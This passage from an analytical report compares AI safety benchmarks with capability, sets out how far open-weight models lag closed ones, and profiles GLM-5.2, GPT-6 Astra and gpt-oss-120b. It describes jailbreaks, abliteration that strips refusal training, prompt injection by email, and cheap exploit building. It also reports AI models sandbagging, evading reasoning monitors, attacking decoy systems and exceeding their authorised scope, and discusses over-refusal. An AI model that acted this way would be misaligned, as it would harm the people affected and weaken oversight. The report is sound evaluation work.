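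Whether a safety measure rises with capability can depend on the formula used. For example, a model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it assigns its answers a 70% probability. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model always assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time, while another always assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but for a yes-or-no outcome the first gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the score also improves with accuracy. Among language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of 0.20.

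### What the correlations can establish

Ren and colleagues judge whether a correlation is high by comparing it with the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, which was 0.68. That average is rather too low a standard. A score that combines 12 tests is less noisy than any one of them, so each test should correlate more strongly with the combined score than with another single test. The combined score captured 71% of the variation, so a typical capability benchmark would have a correlation with it of about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come very close to that. Chatbot Arena, at 0.62, looks less like a pure capability test than Ren and colleagues suggest.

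A property can still be important when it correlates highly with capability. People are safer if a medical chatbot gives true answers, whatever the cause. But the property will probably improve as models do, and a company that reports the improvement as a safety achievement is taking credit for what would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues would rather have safety researchers work on problems that persist or get worse as models improve.

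They also challenge the hope that capability is a "rising tide that lifts all boats". More capable models were more truthful, but they also knew more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, as the last row of the table shows. An average of those results could stay flat while the danger from misuse rose. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good, since a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one.

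### Later tests of the same question

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a much broader check with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the analysis. They confirmed the earlier result on several points. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to score worse. The main findings held for models from before and after October 2024, so they are unlikely to be specific to one generation.

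The two studies seem to disagree about bias, since the three main bias tests in *Safetywashing* had little connection with capability. The result depends heavily on which questions and which score researchers use. BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, has questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy matched scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. *Safetywashing* had reported a correlation of 0.77 with capability for the BBQ questions whose context supplies the answer, and a weak negative correlation for the ambiguous questions. Companies often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

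Refusal is a clear exception to the pattern. Models that scored better on refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on over-refusal, because they also refused more harmless requests. A good refusal score may therefore come from a model that is too cautious to be of much use, and readers need both scores to tell whether it does.

The same research casts doubt on a general safety score. Benchmarks that claimed to test the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently, while benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge tended to agree with one another even when they tested different things. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) similarly reports that, in the *Safetywashing* data, many of the safety benchmarks whose scores didn't track capability also had very little correlation with one another, apart from the three on resisting attacks.

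*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on safety benchmarks for AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, with a composite of two knowledge tests. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting attacks on safeguards. When the safety tests were extended to about 40 models, the correlation changed to −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting attacks. The samples are small and the work is exploratory, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the results provide no evidence that agents become reliably safer as they become more knowledgeable.

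Small samples can easily mislead. At an earlier stage of that project, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a strong trade-off. When they tested 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They also found that on one benchmark, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models. Another benchmark counts an agent as safe if it tries to do something harmful and fails. That rule favours incompetent models, and the top score went to Llama-3.1-8B, which had one of the lowest knowledge scores.

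### AISI's safeguard results

AISI measures safeguards more directly, by how long experts need to get around them. For biological misuse, its testers looked for an attack that worked across a range of harmful requests on each of two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. They needed 10 minutes for the first model and over 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. They succeeded both times, and got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

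A 40-fold increase is a real improvement, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. But seven hours is only one working day for a determined group with the right skills. The test also measures only whether the model complied with the request, not whether the person asking could have used the answer.

Two models are too few to show a trend, and AISI chose biological misuse, where companies have put in unusual effort. It is among the best defended categories, partly because a strict filter there disrupts fewer legitimate uses. The same model was often much easier to break in other categories, and some very recent models failed against simple attacks that anybody could find. AISI itself says that progress can look rapid or slight depending on which systems and kinds of request a tester picks.

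AISI tested whether capability explained the differences in robustness between models, using data from a separate public competition in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's GPQA score with the average success rate of attacks on it. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (a correlation of about 0.31, positive or negative). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money a company spends on building and testing its defences, and to which of its models it chooses to protect.

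Ren and colleagues list GPQA as a safety benchmark because researchers had proposed using it to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. AISI uses it as its measure of capability, which seems the more accurate label given the 0.78 in the earlier table.

### Why the findings are compatible

The findings that safety scores follow capability and that robustness barely does come from different kinds of test, and they largely agree where the tests overlap. The three attack-resistance benchmarks in *Safetywashing* had correlations of −0.28, −0.31 and −0.43 with capability, and AISI's 0.31 is about the same size. Both suggest that a company can't expect its safeguards to get stronger just because its model becomes more capable.

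Whether readiness rises with capability depends on what is being measured. More capable models score higher on tests of ethical or factual knowledge. They score lower on tests that reward knowing little about weapons, unless the developer intervenes. Resistance to attack depends mainly on the developer's investment. The relationship is less clear for behaviour without an attacker, because more capable models did worse on several tests but the pattern was weaker in the larger sample of agents.

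Wang and colleagues provide some further evidence that the developer matters. After adjusting for knowledge, they found that models' safety still differed by company. The company accounted for roughly a third of the remaining differences in the blackmail and leaking tests, and over half in the tests of resistance to attack. They don't claim that company policy caused this, and each company contributed only a few models, but the result is what one would expect if AISI is right about investment.

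These correlations all compare models with one another, so they don't show whether companies improve protections over time in response to rising capability. Safety frameworks are meant to make companies do this. The company names a dangerous ability in advance and promises stronger protections once a model has it. Under a well-designed framework, readiness would rise with capability because the developer chose to link them. The Future of Life Institute found that companies rarely give their thresholds as numbers, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the promised protections are required. OpenAI's leadership can also override its safety advisory group.

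The ranking of companies offers some support for a link between capability and safety readiness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the index and make some of the most capable models. They have more money for safety teams and get more attention from regulators than smaller rivals. But nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and xAI failed despite being one of the leading American developers.

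### Whether capable models can improve readiness

Better models could also raise readiness by doing safety research themselves. This is compatible with every correlation above, because a model that isn't safer may still help people build a better filter, search for weaknesses before criminals do, or read far more of another model's output than any human team could. AISI already uses AI models to mark answers in its biology tests, and developers use them to monitor conversations. If safety research is short of skilled labour, models that supply it cheaply ought to speed it up.

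This is a good reason to expect that capability *can* help. Whether it does depends on the people in charge of the models, who could instead use the same labour to make the next model more capable. If they split the labour evenly, work on protections and capability would both speed up, but protections could still fall behind a threat that was growing faster.

Developers also need to be able to trust the assistant. AISI found that models can sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when instructed to, though it had seen no model do so of its own accord in its test runs. Its detection methods became less accurate when it moved from small models to a larger one on a more complex task, partly because they had trouble telling sandbagging from honest mistakes. This is a problem for anyone who plans to have capable models check each other's work, because those models' mistakes will be the hardest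 to interpret.

Companies could take many of the missing safety steps without new research or a more capable model. For example, Meta could stop enforcing its non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI could finish external testing before its staff use a model widely. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai could each publish a safety framework.

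## How far open-weight models lag and what the lag means

The open-weight lag is a difference between two dates. If an open-weight model comes out on date D and scores S on a test, its lag on that test is

lag = D − T(S)

where T(S) is the earliest date on which a closed model scored S or higher. To apply the formula, a researcher has to choose a test, a list of closed models and a rule for what counts as a release. Depending on those choices, estimates for the open models of 2026 run from about two months to about ten.

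### Lag in months and gap in points

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gave it 151.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first closed model to reach that score was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days, or five months.

The gap in points compares the best closed and the best open model on the same day. On 20 April the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had 157.7 points and Kimi K2.6 had 151.6, a gap of 6.1. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to 7.8. Kimi K2.6's lag at release was still 153 days, because that lag is counted from the date a closed model first reached 151.6, which later releases don't change.

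A gap in points converts into months only if progress is steady. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 7.8 points is between six and seven months of progress. If closed models jump ahead, the gap in points grows immediately, but the lag in months grows only later, when open models take longer than usual to match the jump.

After an open model is released, the lag grows each day until a better open model appears. If none had followed Kimi K2.6 by 28 May, people who relied on open models would have been 191 days behind on that date. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes this growth because it averages the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May.

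That average is four months, but it depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average rises to six months. The four-month figure is more useful for estimating how soon an open model might plausibly match a dangerous closed one, while the six-month figure is better for a buyer comparing products.

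### The published estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated the lag differently. It measured the time between the first closed and the first open model to reach each score, then averaged those times. It was lenient here too, counting DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The gap sometimes closed altogether. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

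Two government bodies run their own tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. AISI gives the details of its cyber estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Epoch AI has published two newer figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *Open-weight models*, a dated list of Epoch AI's research, includes a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

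| Source and date | Test | Models | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | Best open and closed models since January 2023 | Average time between first closed and first open model at each score | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | Daily average | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | 16 benchmarks in five fields, some private | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | Statistical scale similar to the ECI | About 8 months |
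| CAISI, July 2026 | Benchmarks in four fields, some private | GLM-5.2 and leading US models | Same scale, with a separate one for cyber | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Cyber | Open models from January to September 2025 | Closest closed model | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 cyber tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closest closed model | 4 to 7 months |
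| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Leading open and closed models | Comparison on one benchmark | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier | Date when closed models had the same score | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's two general estimates are weak evidence that the lag has grown. The later figure of four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval, and the method changed between the two estimates.

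AISI's finding that the cyber lag has shrunk has better support, at least up to June. GLM-5.2's four-month lag on the 70 shorter tasks held at every level of difficulty, from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for someone with ten years in the field. The evidence from AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks is weaker, because there are only a few of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

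In the simulated attacks, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse than the headline range suggests. It got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders at cyber tasks. By the formula, DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by at least seven months on that test.

Barry's longer estimate from October need not contradict AISI's. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen. AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. Closed models from six to seven months before GLM-5.3 predate both April models, so on this index the best open model had still not matched the April jump, and the lag had grown since.

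The gap between open-weight and closed models at a given date can be large. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. It reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. Kimi K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, which the leading models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Its score came from partial credit for earlier steps, which made it look closer than it was to the ability that matters most to an attacker.

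### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they test different fields. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, but on cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. A defender who relied on the overall lag would have overestimated the time she had to prepare by about two months.

The measured gap also depends on how difficult the test is. On GPQA's science questions, CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, the same models scored 44%, 60% and 78%, respectively. GPQA is close to saturation, so it no longer shows much of a gap.

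PortBench is also private, which may matter even more, because developers can't easily tune a model to questions they have never seen. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests, including some private ones, before it saw any results, and it rated V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

A 2026 comparison found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In 2026, the lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the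 eight private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap had grown since R1 on both kinds of benchmark.

That factor of two is a rough estimate. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so some of the apparent effect of privacy could come from their subject matter. Several of the private tests also weren't fully secret. Closed models may have benefited from luck too, since the first model to cross a threshold has often scored unusually well by chance, and most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones. Still, CAISI found a similar lag with different tests, so the longer figure is hard to dismiss.

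Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how a model's familiarity with test material can affect its results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which can make a planted change easy to spot. Cutting off the model's internet access doesn't prevent this. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so their scores are also in doubt, and the finding doesn't show whether recall makes the measured lag too large or too small.

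Poor hosting can make an open model look worse than it is. A closed model normally runs on servers its developer has chosen and tuned, but anyone can host an open one, and some hosts do it badly. Testers who want to keep their questions private often avoid Chinese developers' own services, so private tests may be especially likely to underrate these models. CAISI tries to prevent this: it downloads the weights, runs them on its own rented servers and checks that it can reproduce some of the developer's published scores. Smaller choices about how to run a test also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a form of instructions that Z.ai recommends. Its ExploitBench score was 21% in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. For Kimi K3, hosting limited the testers to a few evaluations, and the model's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench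 alone.

The lag also depends on whether unreleased closed models count, though nobody outside the company can test them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter analysis from August 2026, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have far better models internally than Z.ai and Moonshot AI, but take months to release them. Chinese developers use those months to keep improving. Suppose a US company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The lag is four months from the public release and seven from the model's completion. Because the formula takes the earliest date, including unreleased models can lengthen the lag but never shorten it.

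The right list of models depends on the purpose. Somebody studying which companies are ahead in research should count unreleased models. A network defender would measure the lag from when access to a closed model begins, because a model that no defender can use gives her no time to prepare. CAISI's list compares Chinese models with American ones. This is currently almost the same as comparing open models with closed ones, but Alibaba also keeps some models closed and OpenAI has published open weights.

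The release date of the open model needs the same care. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the choice of date changes the lag by up to eleven days. The difference was larger for GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Abdullahi, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, reports that Z.ai held back the weights while it completed safety work. For open-weight diffusion, D should be the day on which anybody can download the weights, because the model is still closed until then.

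### Availability, adoption and use

The lag measures what people can obtain, not how many of them have it or what they do with it, so a lag can be short even when open models get very little use. DeepSeek-R1 came about four months after o1-preview, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they have a point about the contrast with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

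Paid access can spread a capability much further than open weights do, because most people who use AI have never downloaded a model. But the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the product. Many people also pay a company to run an open model for them. Fireworks, one such host, processes over 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's paid interface for developers at the end of March. The host can monitor its customers too, but they can take the same model elsewhere and run it in private.

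AI adoption depends on more than the open-weight lag. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. The open-weight lag is the same everywhere, since a model that is free to download in one country is usually free to download in others. The differences in adoption have more to do with money, skills and computers.

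Evidence that someone has used an open model in an attack is harder to find than evidence that such a model could help with one. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. This is evidence of actual malicious use, but it is less certain evidence of open-weight diffusion, because an open-source agent is a program that directs a model, and that model can be closed.

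The defensive side offers a clearer case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. One successful defence shows that open models can help a defender with good engineers. Most hospitals lack them, so Papadatos' objection is serious even if Delangue is right about his own company.

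### What it costs to run an open model

The weights of GLM-5.2 are free, and its licence allows commercial use, but running it takes expensive hardware. CAISI rented servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. It ran a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed. Even at 8 bits, a model with a trillion parameters, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, takes up about a terabyte. The graphics card in a good home computer has a few dozen gigabytes of memory at most.

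A capability therefore appears in open-weight models before home computers can run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A criminal group that can rent a server only has to wait for an open model with the capability. The longer wait matters for people who have no budget or don't want a hosting company to know what they are doing.

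Most users avoid the hardware problem by paying a host for each token. AISI compared the advertised prices of open models with those of the closed models they roughly matched:

| Model | 100-million-token simulated attack | Average cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

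The costs per task are based on tasks that both models in a pair always solved, so they can be compared between the first two rows and between the last two. AISI didn't run the open models on the developers' own services, and its actual costs may have differed from those shown.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's extremely low figure probably has a lot to do with its price for repeated text. During a long attack, a model repeatedly rereads its earlier notes and results, and developers charge less for text the system has already processed. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2's price for this repeated text as $0.26 per million tokens, while CAISI's page lists DeepSeek V4 Pro's as $0.0145. At those rates, 100 million repeated tokens would cost $26 with GLM-5.2 and $1.45 with DeepSeek.

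Open models aren't always much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model that scored slightly lower on its overall scale. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. AISI's comparison makes the saving look larger because it uses older flagship models that were expensive from the start.

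Producing an attack costs little. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and with 20 minutes of human attention. In a separate test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into exploits before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. An organised criminal group could easily afford either price, though a beginner might need more time and money because researchers with relevant skills set up both tests.

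### Why a release cannot be undone

A company that discovers people misusing its closed model can add a filter, ban the users or switch the model off, because the model runs on the company's servers. Once the company publishes the weights, other people have complete copies that they can pass on and run on private machines. Deleting the download page doesn't remove those copies, and people with bad intentions can ignore any safer version the company publishes later. A licence that forbids misuse is also unlikely to deter criminals.

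Refusal training is the main protection included in the weights themselves. A common way to remove it, called abliteration, is to find the part of the model's internal activity associated with refusing and edit the weights to suppress that activity. According to Kumari, Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 and the model still performed most of its normal tasks.

Users may not even need to remove a model's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product and has an interest in this conclusion. But AISI and CAISI also say that users can remove a model's refusals once they have its weights, so the wider point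 about open weights doesn't depend on these figures.

Open-weight models are also valuable partly because their release is permanent. A hospital that builds a system on a closed model has to start again if the developer changes or retires the model, while an open model will work the same way for as long as the hospital keeps a copy. The hospital can also keep patients' data on its own machines. AISI warns about the risk of misuse but uses open weights for some of its safety research.

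Because released weights can't be recalled, a longer lag doesn't mean that people can do less with open models. If every developer stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow by a day each day, but GLM-5.3 would remain just as useful to anyone who had it. It might become more useful, because people can train a downloaded model further for a particular task or write better software to direct it. AISI didn't try to tune the open models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. An assessor who reports the lag should therefore also report what the best available open model can do, and test that model again after its release.

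## Three models scored on all three measures

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are open-weight models released ten months apart. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is closed and far more capable than either. Because diffusion describes the whole supply of models, each model's diffusion entry has to cover who can obtain the model and how many months separate it from its closed or open counterparts.

### GLM-5.2

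In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. It measured capability on a scale fitted to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The scale is simpler than the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because it has no slopes, so a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points ahead should solve ten out of eleven.

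GLM-5.2's overall position combines uneven results. It scored 91% on GPQA's science questions, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 21% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. It did significantly worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

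Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) also puts GLM-5.2's cyber ability in the range of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with lower reliability. The model solved three self-contained tasks that took several steps of exploitation, but none of the long attack scenarios, where it often got through the early stages and then failed to build on them. Similarly, in AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

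Tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to conflict. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology (biology that serves both medicine and weapons), according to The Next Web's account of a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals.

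The wording of the requests probably explains most of the difference. CAISI's 30 requests were single questions with a clearly stated malicious purpose. CAISI also gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, allowing it up to 300 messages to work on them, and it never refused. An attacker may only need to leave out the malicious purpose to avoid a refusal. This explanation is a guess, because The Next Web doesn't describe how SaferAI worded its tasks, but AISI also reports that safeguards barely interfered with its cyber tests. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than the other Chinese models it tested.

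The model's protections are better against attackers who hide instructions in the emails that a company's AI agent reads. None of the public attacks of this kind that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as American closed ones, against attacks that CAISI developed for each model. A business that wants an assistant to sort its email may reasonably call GLM-5.2 fairly safe, but a network defender worried that the assistant's owner will misuse it would not. Z.ai has not published a safety framework, which also counts against the model's readiness.

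Diffusion is the simplest part of the profile. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. The weights total 1.51 terabytes and are under the permissive MIT licence. The lag on CAISI's tests was about six months overall and about four months on cyber.

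This profile suggests spending on defence. Network defenders should assume that anyone who can rent a large server can use a model roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, without Claude's safeguards. The model struggles with long attacks, so a skilled person directing it is a more likely threat than a fully automated break-in. Fixing known flaws quickly should therefore help a good deal. Regulators can ask hosting companies to put a filter in front of the model, and they can press Z.ai about its next release.

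Z.ai took more care with the successor, GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company planned to wait two weeks before releasing the weights. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.2's scores are still correct, but defenders now have to prepare for a stronger model.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has a High level and, above it, a Critical one. On 1 September 2026 it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model to get that designation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

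- Without human help, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the test's material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra took full control of the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

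Those results are for Astra with special access for security work, which most customers don't have. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but that OpenAI blocks requests to create exploits.

OpenAI's main figure for the safeguards is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but whether it is enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards that the refusal rate doesn't measure, including misuse classifiers and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. These safeguards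 matter a great deal for a model at this level.

OpenAI also tested how Astra behaves when no user is trying to misuse it. In July 2026, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test. OpenAI then built a simulation from the hardest tasks in that test and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

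OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. The same document reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors in sabotage exercises. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Still, one of the main ways to catch misbehaviour got weaker even though Astra's refusals got stronger, and a single readiness grade would require weighing one change against the other.

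Astra's weights are private, and OpenAI opened access in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more defenders. Nobody can calculate an open-weight lag for Astra until an open model matches it. If lags of four to seven months continued, an open model would match Astra between January and April 2027, though such a large jump may take longer to copy.

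OpenAI chose restricted access, which suits this profile. It expects its checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security. A government would therefore want to find out quickly which hospitals, power companies and software maintainers have access to the full cyber functions, since they have the most to gain from a head start. It would also want outsiders to repeat the safeguard tests, because the figures above come from OpenAI's own tests.

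Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Capability had moved ahead of safety readiness in an area where OpenAI had just reported a clear improvement in GPT-6 Astra.

### gpt-oss-120b

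OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the risk of a release by counting how often the model refused harmful prompts, but that count applies only to the published version, which an attacker can retrain. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it and tested the result (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

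They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and left its other abilities intact. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with 264 practice challenges.

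Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the High level in both fields. If the worst version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should also be below High, provided the retraining had brought out nearly all the capability an attacker could.

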